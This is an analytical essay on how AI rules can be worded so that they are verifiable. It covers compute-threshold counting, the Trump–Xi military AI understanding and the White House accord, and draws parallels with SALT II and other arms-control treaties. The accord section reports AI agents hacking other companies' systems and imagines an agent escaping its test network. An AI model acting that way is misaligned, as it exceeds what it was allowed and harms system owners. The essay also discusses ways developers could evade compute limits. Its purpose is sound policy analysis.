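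An invented developer with exact meters shows how much depends on the counting rule. The threshold in this example is 10²⁶ operations.

| Work | Operations | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7.0 × 10²⁵ | 0.70 × 10²⁶ |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 0.95 × 10²⁶ |
| Generating synthetic data | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.15 × 10²⁶ |
| Abandoned runs | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.30 × 10²⁶ |

The running total passes the threshold in the third row, but the order of the rows is arbitrary. Pretraining counts under any sensible rule. Adding any two of the other three items takes the total over the threshold, but adding only one does not. A 2 per cent error in the meters would not change any of these results. Until someone chooses a rule for what counts, even exact metering cannot establish whether the developer passed 10²⁶.

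The computing on California's list adds up to 0.95 × 10²⁶ operations for this developer, just short of the threshold. The model is a frontier model if slightly more than a quarter of the work of generating synthetic data also counts as "computing for the original training run". The EU's description does include synthetic data, but pretraining alone is seven times the EU threshold, so the model exceeds it either way.

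New York's 2025 wording would also have made the answer depend on prices. If an H100 performs 400 trillion operations a second and costs $2 an hour, this developer's pretraining costs $97 million and its reinforcement learning adds $35 million. Someone would have had to decide whether the "final training run" included reinforcement learning to know whether the model met the $100 million condition.

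Abandoned training runs are hard to classify. If engineers stop a run because it is going badly and start over, none of its operations shaped the finished model's weights, so it seems odd to count them as part of that model's training. But the failed run may have taught the engineers which settings to use. And if failed runs did not count, a developer could relabel an inconvenient stretch of training as a failed experiment. Inspectors could check whether the finished model had started from the supposedly abandoned one, but they could not determine by inspection whether a genuine failure should count.

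Synthetic data raises a further problem, because generating it is the same kind of computation as answering a customer's question. The two differ in what the developer does with the output. A company might save its chatbot's answers in March and train a new model on them in September. If nobody had decided in March what to do with the saved answers, a monitor watching the chips could not have classified the work correctly, however good its sensors were. The drafters would have to decide whether the later use adds the March operations to the total, and how to divide them if the same answers help to train five models.

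### When a training run begins and ends

Engineers usually train several small models to choose settings for the main run, and they keep adjusting the main model afterwards. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins at the start of its "large pre-training run", and anything the same provider does to it later, even after release, counts as further development of the same model. A developer therefore cannot restart the count by renaming an updated model. But the count has no natural end, because the developer can always train a saved model further.

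Suppose a developer stops at 8 × 10²⁵ operations, saves the model and releases it. The managers have not decided whether to continue, so it is undetermined whether the model will pass 10²⁶ operations. With 100,000 H100s, the developer could perform the remaining 2 × 10²⁵ operations in less than six days.

California and the EU base some duties on the computing power a developer plans to use. In California, a company can be a frontier developer once it has begun training a model for which it "intends to use" enough computing power. Under the EU AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold or it becomes known that the model will. Under the guidelines, providers should estimate the total computing power before the large pretraining run starts.

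Investigators can look for a plan in budgets, chip reservations and internal messages before the event happens, which is better than waiting for the last operation. This works less well when the plan is conditional. For example, managers might agree to continue only if the model scores above 70 per cent on a test next week. One lawyer would say the managers intend to use the extra computing power if the score justifies it, and another would say they have not yet formed an intention. Reading the minutes of the meeting would not settle the disagreement, because both lawyers accept what the minutes record.

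A plan can also change too quickly for the notice to be useful. If the managers decided on a Monday to continue training, the model would pass 10²⁶ operations by the weekend, about eight days before the notice was due under a two-week deadline like the EU's.

Late notice is a fairly small matter under a law that mainly requires reports and safety plans. It would be much more serious under the treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would halt dangerous advances in AI while preserving access to current, safe applications. If such a treaty enforced the halt with a limit on training, passing the limit would itself be the violation, and notice a week later would be useless.

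### Runs split among sites and firms

A developer could train one model in four data centres, with 3 × 10²⁵ operations in each. The total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ would exceed a threshold of 10²⁶ applied to the model, but no site would exceed the same threshold applied to each site. The California, EU and New York thresholds all apply to the model, so splitting the training across sites makes no legal difference, but it makes the operations harder to trace because the verifier needs records from every site.

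Splitting the work among firms is harder to deal with. Two independent firms might each train a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and later combine the models into a single system. Counting by model gives two separate totals before the merger and one combined total after it. While the firms are still negotiating, nobody can say which count will apply. Merging the models might take little computation, so a monitor watching for a large training run could miss the combined total passing the threshold.

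A rule that combined the work of all companies under common control would catch some of these arrangements. California already combines revenue this way when it decides which frontier developers are large enough for its strictest duties. But such a rule would miss independent partners, and one that combined the work of any firms that cooperated would also cover ordinary suppliers.

A supplier of synthetic data might spend 9 × 10²⁵ operations training the model that writes the data, and it is unclear whether a customer should count those operations too. A customer that used 7 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and bought data that took 2 × 10²⁵ to generate would have a total of 0.9 × 10²⁶ without the supplier's training and 1.8 × 10²⁶ with it. New York's 2025 text did not rely on such a total for *distillation*, where a developer uses a larger model or its outputs to train a smaller one with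 similar abilities. It treated the smaller model as a frontier model if the larger one was a frontier model and the smaller one's own computing cost more than $5 million.

### The Trump–Xi understanding on military AI

The understanding that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reportedly reached in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 contains no numerical threshold, and the two governments have described their talks differently.

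China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi saying the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It does not mention military use. The next day, Trump told reporters he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), nobody announced what these would contain, when negotiators would draft them or how they would apply.

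The account of the military promise comes from the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who spoke on television that same day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes three versions. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's preferred term for AI, short for "super intelligence". He then said that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

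Bessent may have meant the same thing each time, but as rules the three would have different effects.

| Invented situation | Humans involved in any military decision AI makes | AI not autonomous in major actions | Human involved in launching a major operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software reroutes a fuel convoy and nobody approves it | Broken | Kept, as the action is hardly major | Kept |
| A general orders an air campaign, and software then chooses and strikes every target | Broken, unless the original order is enough | Probably broken | Kept |
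| An officer approves each strike in that campaign after looking at it for five seconds | Depends on what "involved" means | Depends on what "autonomous" means | Kept |
| An air defence battery in automatic mode fires at incoming aircraft | Depends on whether switching on the mode is enough | Also depends on whether the action is major | Also depends on whether this is a major operation |

Whether an action is "major" could depend on the number of weapons, the expected deaths, the target or the risk of a wider war. Two hundred cheap drones sent as decoys might be less important than one missile aimed at a nuclear command post, and a cyberattack on a power grid might involve no weapons in the usual sense. If the test is the action's consequences, its status may be undetermined when it begins, because a small strike could turn out to have started a war.

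The term "involved" is no clearer. Suppose software recommends 960 targets during an officer's eight-hour shift, and the officer approves nearly all of them, with an average of 30 seconds for each. Or suppose the software proceeds unless the officer objects within ten seconds. Even an observer who knew exactly what the officer saw and thought would need a standard for how much attention is enough. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, warns that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

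Outside sensors would contribute almost nothing here. A satellite would record the same launcher firing the same missile whether an officer or a program had chosen the target. The difference would be in software settings, access permissions, standing orders and the habits of the command post. Timing might help in rare cases, but a foreign observer would seldom know when the radar first detected the target. If a battery fired half a second after that detection, no person would have considered the target, although someone might have authorised automatic fire in advance.

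Inspectors with access to the command post could learn more by reading the code to check whether it required confirmation, or by slipping false targets into an exercise. If officers approved 97 of 100 false targets, their approval would look like a formality. But the governments would have to agree on a pass mark, and a software update could remove the confirmation step soon after the inspectors left. Neither military would readily show a rival the software that controls its weapons.

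It is also unclear whether both presidents made the promise. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included it. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* adds that neither government has publicly explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. A transcript of the meeting could show whether Xi accepted one of Bessent's versions, so this part of the doubt is due to missing evidence. Xi's remark about human control is compatible with all three versions but too general to confirm any of them.

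Xi and President Biden had reached a firmer understanding earlier, in November 2024, when they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". According to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, the quotation comes from a White House statement, and an official Chinese summary echoed the point. "Human control" was undefined then too, but the promise covered a single, recognisable decision, and both governments had put it in writing.

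### Whose intention the White House accord means

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. "Super Intelligence" here refers to AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. Each company promises internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of its board to oversee the work.

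The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord at length. Among other things, the accord requires controls to ensure that a company's models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This requirement was a response to reports from OpenAI and Anthropic that their AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked into other companies' systems.

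The quoted clause does not specify whose intention matters, and journalists have interpreted it differently. The Standard (2026), carrying a Reuters report, says the auditors' job is to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* says that AI systems should not hack or access systems "unintentionally", which suggests an accident by the AI itself. On that reading, the clause would not cover an agent that deliberately broke into a stranger's server.

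The developer, the user and the owner of the system that the AI enters may all want different things.

| Invented case | Did the developer intend it? | Did the user intend it? | Did the system's owner intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal uses a public model to break into a bank | No | Yes | No |
| A developer builds a hacking tool for an intelligence agency, which uses it abroad | Yes | Yes | No |
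| An agent under test leaves the test network and enters a stranger's server | No | No | No |
| An agent finds a public database that its user did not know about | Perhaps never considered | Perhaps never considered | Yes |

The third case is a breach on every reading in the table, and it resembles the incidents that worried the signatories, so the clause clearly covers some conduct. Whether the other cases are breaches depends on the reading. The fourth case raises a separate difficulty because developers give agents general abilities and users give them general goals, and often nobody has considered the particular route an agent takes. Even complete knowledge of the designers' thinking would reveal no intention about that database, for or against.

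If "unintended" means that nobody specifically intended the access, useful agents break the rule routinely, because people use them to find steps they have not thought of themselves. The rule is much narrower if "unintended" means that the access goes against somebody's intentions. It is also unclear whether "in unintended ways" applies to both "hack" and "access" or only to "access". If it applies only to "access", models must never hack at all, and the rule would prohibit a security company from using a model to attack a client's network at the client's request.

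Even an auditor with perfect logs would have to choose what counts as unintended access. Suppose the logs show 1,000 occasions on which a company's AI agents entered outside systems. In 12 the agent went against the company's written instructions, in 40 it lacked the system owner's permission, and in 310 it took a route nobody had considered. The auditor could correctly report 12, 40 or 310 cases of unintended access, depending on the definition used.

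Two companies' reports would then be hard to compare, particularly because the accord has no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Trump also signed an executive order that day asking for a federal definition of "super intelligence" within 60 days, but defining the technology would not help determine whose intentions count.

### When loose wording is useful

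Drafters have a good reason to leave some terms open, because training methods change. A counting rule that covered only pretraining would have left out reinforcement learning, however much of it developers later used. California's phrase "other material modifications" can cover a training method not yet invented. A closed list would be easier to apply now, but developers could evade it more easily later. Under the White House accord, signatories are expected to meet and write standards, and governments might later turn its steps into law. On this view, it is sensible to agree on a direction first and settle the details after seeing some cases.

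The reply is strongest when someone is going to settle the terms. The European Commission has published guidelines and can amend the EU threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the state's definition of a frontier model. A company that misreads "material modifications" can correct a filing. Some cases are clear in the meantime. For example, a developer at 5 × 10²⁶ operations is over California's threshold however the operations are counted.

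Details can also go in a separate document that is easier to change. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, cites the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which leaves some matters to agreements between each country and the IAEA. The draft still puts provisional numbers in its main text to make the proposal more concrete.

The reply is weaker when applied to the accord on unintended access. The companies have promised to meet, share an interest in avoiding another break-in, and lose little by starting with a broad phrase. But they are writing the standards for their own conduct. If each adopts the reading that yields the fewest incidents, the broad wording will protect the companies without helping anyone else learn about the technology.

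So far, the reply hardly holds for the Trump–Xi understanding. The two militaries are rivals, and each would decide in secret what "involved" and "major" meant for its own forces. A mistaken reading might be discovered only after a weapon had fired. The vague promise may still have helped to get both presidents talking about the subject. The joint guardrails would be a natural place to define the terms, but there was no date for negotiations when Trump announced the guardrails on 20 November.

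## Writing rules that monitoring can check

If American and Chinese officials ever draft their joint guardrails for military AI, they could replace the vague condition that a human be "involved" with a requirement inspectors can check, such as a lock that an officer must open with a key before a launcher will fire. Inspectors could see whether a launcher had the lock, but not whether the officer who turned the key had thought about the target.

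The lock would be an *observable proxy*, something measurable that a rule controls in place of what its drafters care about. A clear proxy removes much of the doubt about what a rule means. It can also mean that inspectors don't have to predict a use that nobody has decided on, because they only need to check whether a launcher has the lock. However, the rule will permit some dangerous conduct and prohibit some that is harmless.

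### Counting missiles by their test flights

SALT II would have limited each side to 1,200 launchers for long-range missiles with several independently targeted warheads. Satellites could count silos but could not show how many warheads were on the missile inside. Lowenthal (1982) writes in *The START Proposal* that only physical inspection could establish the number for certain. He thought Moscow would probably refuse such inspections and Washington might too. Inspectors would also have had to keep returning, because a crew could change the warheads after each visit.

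The negotiators of SALT II (1979) based its counting rules on test flights, which each side could watch from a distance. A missile counted as a multiple-warhead missile if its type had been flight-tested with two or more independently targetable warheads, even if that type had also flown with one. Every launcher of a type tested with such missiles counted too, except those used only for testing and training.

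Test flights were a good proxy because a state could not easily do without them. Lowenthal cites testimony by Defence Secretary Harold Brown that a weapon needs 20 to 30 tests to be considered reliable. A government that skipped the tests to stay under the limit would have had multiple-warhead missiles it could not trust.

The rule avoided an argument about what each silo held. One such argument had already started over two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk. In *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, Iklé told Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that Soviet negotiators would count all launchers for three types of missile but wanted those two fields treated as a special case. The signed treaty counted every intercontinental missile launcher in both areas, whatever missile it held.

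Under this rule, each Soviet SS-18 took up one of the treaty's 1,200 places, whether it carried one, eight or ten warheads. So did each American Poseidon missile, which the navy had tested with 14 warheads, and each Soviet SS-17, tested with four. The count therefore overstated the threat from single-warhead SS-18s and ignored large differences among the other missiles.

The errors would have mattered more if the parties had used test records to count warheads instead of launchers. In 1982 President Reagan proposed a cap of 5,000 missile warheads for each side, with no more than 2,500 on land-based intercontinental missiles. The United States had 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each, or 1,650 in all, but it had tested the type with seven. At seven each, they would have counted as 3,850 warheads and alone exceeded the land-based limit. Lowenthal adds that a government would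 then have had a reason to load every missile fully, since each would be counted as fully loaded.

States can also evade rules that rely on proxies. A state could test a missile carrying only three warheads but have it perform the manoeuvres for releasing ten, and would learn much of what a full test would show. SALT II therefore limited the number of release manoeuvres in a test flight, whether or not a warhead was released.

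Better access can let drafters do without the proxy. According to *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers*, New START counted a launcher as deployed only if it contained a missile, whereas the earlier START treaty had "considered" launchers to contain missiles. New START's warhead limit likewise covered only the warheads on deployed missiles. These counts were more accurate, but they relied on inspections.

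### Making aircraft look different

Air forces adapt bombers for other jobs, and from above a tanker may look much like the bomber it came from. SALT II treated every aircraft of a heavy bomber type as a heavy bomber unless it had "functionally related observable differences". These were visible features indicating that the aircraft could not do a heavy bomber's job, and each side had to be able to verify them by national technical means. The lack of a bomb bay would presumably have qualified, but a painted label would not. The Soviet Union promised to give such features to 31 Myasishchev tankers within six months after the treaty entered into force.

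This avoided a dispute about purpose, because American officials did not need to know whether Soviet commanders would use the tankers as bombers in a war. The commanders might not have known themselves. They would have had to rebuild the tankers first, and the treaty separately banned converting other aircraft into heavy bombers.

The requirement was looser for distinguishing heavy bombers with long-range cruise missiles from those without. For existing types, any visible external difference was enough, even one with no function, like the red box that later set apart Russia's RS-24 missile. Such a mark shows how the owner has classified an aircraft, but it doesn't stop the owner from putting cruise missiles on an unmarked one.

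The rule had other gaps. A modified tanker would not have counted, although it could help bombers reach more distant targets. The treaty exempted by name the Tupolev-142, an anti-submarine aircraft closely related to a Soviet bomber, without requiring visible differences. It did not list the disputed Backfire as a heavy bomber. Two days before the signing, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, gave President Carter a written statement about the Backfire and confirmed that production would not exceed 30 a year.

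Despite these faults, countable limits were easier to monitor than the alternatives. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States* (1979) judged that American agencies could monitor most of SALT II's counting provisions with high or high-moderate confidence under Soviet practices at the time. It judged limits on the qualities of weapons far more difficult to monitor, and had only low confidence in monitoring some provisions. The treaty never came into force, so its rules were never tested over a full term.

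### How much a proxy can catch

Suppose a proxy rule covers 70 per cent of dangerous cases and sensors detect 80 per cent of breaches. If the sensors work equally well on dangerous and harmless breaches, the regime catches 0.7 × 0.8, or 56 per cent, of the dangerous cases. Perfect sensors would raise this to 70 per cent. The other 30 per cent comply with the rule, so sensors have no breach to detect, and only a better proxy can cover them.

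The proxy will also cover harmless cases. For example, if 100 of 1,000 projects are dangerous, a rule might cover 70 of the dangerous ones and 90 of the harmless ones.

| Proxy and sensors | Dangerous projects caught, out of 100 | Harmless projects caught, out of 900 | Share of catches that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original proxy, 80% detection | 56 | 72 | 44% |
| Original proxy, perfect detection | 70 | 90 | 44% |
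| Broader proxy (covers 90 dangerous, 270 harmless), 80% detection | 72 | 216 | 25% |
| More accurate proxy (covers 90 dangerous, 90 harmless), 80% detection | 72 | 72 | 50% |

With the original proxy, perfect sensors catch 14 more dangerous projects and 18 more harmless ones. The harmless projects did break the rule, so they are not false alarms. Lowering a limit until it covers more dangerous projects is easy, but then most of the projects caught are harmless. Finding a more accurate proxy is better but usually much harder. In this example, the more accurate proxy with the old sensors catches slightly more dangerous projects than the original proxy with perfect sensors.

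The 70 per cent also depends on how people respond to the rule. If they can redesign half of the dangerous projects it covers to fall outside it, coverage drops to 35 per cent, and even perfect sensors would catch no more than that. Something like this happened under SALT I, the 1972 agreement on offensive missiles. The United States thought it had safeguards against replacing light missiles with heavy ones, but the Senate committee reports that the Soviet Union got round them by fitting the much larger SS-19 into a slightly enlarged SS-11 silo.

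SALT II's drafters responded with limits closer to what worried them. They defined a heavy missile by its launch weight or throw-weight, and allowed the volume of a silo to grow by no more than 32 per cent. A state could use the whole allowance by widening a silo by about 15 per cent. Weight was a more accurate proxy, but it is harder for sensors to observe than a silo.

### Why compute thresholds weaken

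Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that a compute threshold is a proxy for what an AI model can do. They think an ideal agreement might allow advanced AI development only after international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. They instead use a limit on training computation because too little is known about AI safety to discuss such a rule in detail.

Computation becomes a weaker proxy for capability as engineers get the same performance from less of it. If the computation needed for a fixed capability falls threefold a year, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later. A developer could then lawfully build an equally capable model under a limit of 10²⁶ operations, using only about a ninth of the limit.

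More efficient training would also make sites harder to detect. A site with 100,000 H100 chips needs about a month to perform 10²⁶ operations. If the computation needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, after two years about 11,000 of the same chips could produce an equally capable model in a month. They would draw roughly 14 megawatts instead of 130, and analysts could more easily mistake the site for an ordinary industrial building. Lowering the threshold to 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations would bring the model back under the rule, but it would not make the site easier to find.

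Nobody knows precisely how fast the computation needed for a given AI result is falling. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI estimated that for image recognition it had halved every 16 months since 2012, a fall of about 1.7-fold a year. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that for language models it had halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of five to 14 months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the yearly efficiency gain had reached about fourfold.

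| Estimate for language models | Yearly fall in computation needed | Needed after two years for what took 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8-fold | 3.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 2.8-fold | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Amodei's guess | 4-fold | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5.3-fold | 3.6 × 10²⁴ |

The highest and lowest figures in the last column differ by a factor of more than eight after only two years. They also may not apply to dangerous skills, because Ho and colleagues studied how well models predict text, and the compute needed for a dangerous skill could fall at a different rate. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued that much of the measured gain depends on scale, so a small developer benefits much less than a large one. If they are right, a fixed threshold may keep out small groups for longer than the table suggests.

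Computation used when a model is run also weakens the threshold. Daley points out that a reasoning model can gain new capabilities from extra computation at this stage, without a new training run. Suppose a model solves a certain problem on one attempt in 20 and its user can recognise a correct answer. With 60 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 95 per cent, but the count of training operations is unchanged. A company could hardly afford 60 attempts at every customer's question, but a government could afford them for a single weapon design.

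Drafters could also limit the computation spent on each task, but much of the work this restricted would be ordinary science and business. They would also have to define a task, since a user can split a long problem into short ones. Daley still considers it defensible to monitor training computation in the near term, because a large run needs chips, power and coordination and can leave evidence before the model is complete. This is a good reason to use a threshold as a warning to look more closely, but a much weaker reason to treat every model below it as safe.

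### Precise rules and broad standards

Instead of choosing a proxy, drafters could state their aim directly and ban "dangerous" AI training. Lawyers call a broad test like this a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argues that rules and standards differ mainly in when someone works out what the law requires. Lawmakers who set a speed limit of 55 miles an hour decide most of this before anyone drives, whereas a ban on "excessive" speed leaves drivers to guess and a court to decide afterwards.

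Precise rules therefore tend to cost more to write, while standards tend to cost more each time someone interprets or applies them. Suppose a rule costs 1,000 units to write and 1 to apply, and a standard costs 100 to write and 10 to apply. The totals are equal at 100 cases, and beyond that the rule is cheaper. By Kaplow's argument, rules are better suited to conduct that is common and much the same each time, and standards to conduct that is rare or varied.

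On this argument, a precise rule suits missile launchers because there are thousands of them and each side checks them repeatedly. In AI, only a few developers train the largest models, and the dangers may differ from one model to the next, which favours a standard. But monitors would have to classify the work of a great many chips every day, which favours a rule. A sensible agreement could use both, with a precise threshold to select models for review and a broader standard for the reviewers to apply.

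Kaplow also warned against assuming that rules must be crude, since drafters can make a rule as detailed as they like. The 2023 US executive order, for instance, set a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousand times lower than its general threshold. The lower threshold covers some dangerous models that the general one would miss, without covering every chatbot of the same size. But a more complex rule is harder to write and to check, and here someone also has to decide how much biological data counts as "mainly".

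He mostly assumes a working legal system, so he understates two problems with using standards between rivals. There may be no court to apply the standard, and engineers cannot calculate a sensor's hit rate for "dangerous training" until someone tells them which training runs count as dangerous.

SALT II uses both approaches within a few lines. It banned storing missiles at launch sites beyond "normal deployment requirements", which the negotiators defined as one missile per launcher. It also banned having more weapons under construction than a "normal construction schedule" would explain, and defined "normal" only as consistent with each side's past or present practice. An inspector could check the storage limit by counting missiles, but the construction limit would have let either side defend an unusually fast programme by citing a fast one from its own past.

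The treaty let each side encrypt the signals from its missile tests, except when this "impedes verification". This standard caused trouble, and *Technology and politics* calls it poorly defined and an attempt to satisfy conflicting aims. A total ban on encryption would have been easy to apply, but it would have exposed information unrelated to the treaty.

Precision also has a drawback, because it shows everyone exactly how far they can go. *Technology and politics* notes that both governments tended to think they could do anything an agreement did not forbid. A developer that stops at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations has complied with a limit of 10²⁶, even if its model is as dangerous as one just over the limit.

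A precise limit is not useful if nobody can measure the difference. SALT II defined a new type of missile partly as one whose length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5 per cent from those of missiles already tested by 1 May 1979. The fixed date was good drafting, because it stopped either side from making a series of 4 per cent changes and comparing each missile only with the last. But SIPRI's book suggests that analysts could detect a 5 per cent change in throw-weight only about half the time. If so, the definition was clear, but analysts often could not tell whether a missile met it.

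### Other drafting tools

Drafters can require the monitored party to announce an activity beforehand. Article XVI of the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (SALT II) required advance notice of intercontinental missile launches, except for single launches from test ranges or deployment areas that were planned to stay within the country's own territory. Advance notice mainly reduces detection ambiguity, because analysts can concentrate on anything unannounced. In Daley's example, an AI agreement would ban any training run above a threshold unless the developer had declared it and let monitors watch. An undeclared run above the threshold would then be a violation whatever its purpose.

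*Technology and politics* gives two reasons why lying in a declaration is risky for a government. First, the government needs accurate figures for its own use, so it must keep a second set of accounts, and more people have to know about a larger fraud. Second, its rivals can compare the declaration with their own intelligence. But if they find a discrepancy, they may have to reveal what they know to ask about it, and the cause may be an honest mistake.

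Declarations also fail if the parties count different things. In the Vienna talks on reducing forces in Europe, NATO and the Warsaw Pact exchanged troop figures but could not agree on which troops to count.

A developer that has not decided how long to train a model could declare the largest run it might carry out and decide later. But if every developer did this, monitors would learn little from the declarations. If developers declared 40 runs a year and only two passed the threshold, monitors would still have to watch all 40.

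Another tool is a *presumption*, which settles a doubtful case one way unless someone shows otherwise, or sometimes regardless of what anyone shows. Under SALT II, a cruise missile flight-tested beyond 600 kilometres counted as long-range, and so did every other missile of its type. The owner could keep a shorter-range version out of that category by making its design visibly different. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, a provider whose model exceeds the threshold can still argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk.

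A presumption decides who loses when the evidence is weak, but it does not improve the evidence. Suppose the power meters of 100 data centre operators fail, and 30 of the operators use the gap to train models in secret. If monitors must prove a violation and can do so in half of the guilty cases, 15 violators escape. If operators must instead show what their chips were doing, and 80 per cent of the innocent ones can, 14 of the 70 innocent operators are wrongly found in violation. No violator escapes under this rule unless it can forge its records. Which rule is better depends on how harmful a secret training run is compared with a wrong finding. Innocent operators may also have to reveal commercial secrets to clear themselves.

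Drafters can ban the steps that lead to a final act when waiting for the act itself would leave too little time to respond. SALT II banned developing, testing and deploying systems for rapidly reloading missile launchers. It also banned both the Soviet SS-16 missile and production of its third stage, so that Moscow could not stockpile that stage and assemble the missile later.

The treaty also specified when some unfinished weapons began to count. Launchers on a new submarine counted once it began sea trials, and a converted bomber counted once it left the workshop. A satellite might see either event. A similar clause for radars would have answered the Soviet argument that nobody could judge the radar at Krasnoyarsk until it was working.

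Rules of this kind can apply while an event is still undetermined because a breach doesn't depend on the final decision. An AI agreement might prohibit undeclared groups of more than, say, 10,000 chips with fast connections between them. The owner of such a group would be in breach before deciding what to train. A weather service that built one for forecasting and failed to declare it would also be in breach, and a total ban would prevent the service from having one even if it declared it.

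A rule that weakens with time needs a date for revision. SALT II was due to expire at the end of 1985, and the parties promised to start negotiating further limits promptly after it took effect. An expiry date forces governments to reconsider an outdated limit, but it also lets each of them demand something new or walk away. The treaty may then lapse without a successor, as New START did.

An AI agreement could avoid repeated negotiations by lowering its threshold automatically. If the threshold started at 10²⁶ operations and drafters divided it by three each year, it would be 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three years. At the slow end of the estimate by Ho and colleagues, a model would still need 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations to reach the original capability, so the threshold would be about 4.5 times too low and would capture many weaker models. At the fast end, a model would need only 6.8 × 10²³, so the threshold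 would be more than five times too high. A formula keeps the rule clear, but the parties would still have to check it against measured progress and decide who could correct it.

Finally, negotiators can decide particular cases before they cause a dispute. SALT II named the missile types that counted as having multiple warheads, and excluded 177 partly dismantled American launchers. For AI, negotiators could use an annex to calculate the total for an imaginary developer and specify whether abandoned runs and synthetic data counted. This would take little effort compared with a later dispute, and it would reduce rule ambiguity for every case that closely resembled the example.

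It is less useful for unfamiliar cases, partly because negotiators often settle a case as a favour and do not want it to guide later ones. The negotiators who exempted the Tupolev-142, for example, added that the exemption set no precedent for other aircraft.

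## Who decides when doubt remains

Because negotiators cannot write a clause for every case and monitors cannot resolve every doubt about the facts, governments have to decide what the rule means, how much undetected cheating they can tolerate, and what to do about a suspected breach.

Sensor performance is relevant to all of these decisions. A government can use a seismic network's hit rate to estimate how many secret tests it would probably miss, but it must still decide how many missed tests it can tolerate. Years of satellite images may show how each party has behaved under a disputed clause, but someone must still decide what the clause requires. After an alarm, a government may be 70 per cent sure of a violation, and it must then choose whether to accuse the other party, ask for an explanation or wait.

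### How much cheating a treaty can tolerate

No treaty has perfect verification. Podvig and Woolf write that from the 1970s, Washington and Moscow wanted to be able to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. Paul Nitze applied this standard when he defended the INF Treaty in the Senate in 1988. He said he had "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union could not deploy a militarily meaningful force of banned missiles for any length of time without the United States getting some sign of it.

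Under this standard, time matters as much as sensor quality. Suppose a state would need 100 hidden missiles to change the military balance and can build five a month, which would take 20 months. Its rival needs eight months to respond, so it must discover the programme within the first 12. If the rival's sensors have a 10 per cent chance of exposing the programme each month, independently of earlier months, it has a 72 per cent chance of finding out in time. Sensors with a 20 per cent monthly chance would raise that to 93 per cent. With the original sensors, cutting the response time to four months would raise the chance from 72 to 81 per cent.

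The result depends heavily on the figure of 100 missiles, which is a military judgment about how many would change the balance. If 50 were enough, the rival would have only two months to discover the programme, and the old sensors would have a 19 per cent chance of detecting it in time.

A government can instead demand strict compliance with every provision. The Reagan administration came close to this over the Krasnoyarsk radar. Although the radar's military significance was doubtful, Washington insisted that Moscow dismantle it completely and would not accept a freeze on construction. The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) likewise states that effective arms control requires countries to "comply fully".

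A government can use military significance to decide which violations its monitoring must be able to catch, and still object to any smaller ones it happens to find. One reason to object, according to Ifft, is that tolerating minor breaches can encourage serious ones. But he adds that missed deadlines, incomplete declarations and similar lapses are so common that many countries, including the United States, would fail a zero-tolerance standard. Strictness does more damage when officials require the monitoring system to catch every breach, because no treaty could meet that requirement.

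An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009), a magazine for American diplomats, gives three questions for judging whether a treaty is "effectively verifiable". Can the United States and its allies detect cheating better than a cheater can hide it? Does the treaty meet American needs, given the other parties' record and the consequences of a violation? Could the United States reverse the damage in time? Better sensors improve detection and may leave more time for a remedy, but they do not change the other parties' record. According to the article, Washington would ask far less of Britain than of North Korea. The article also warns against inspections that have almost no chance of finding anything, because they can convince people that a threat is gone.

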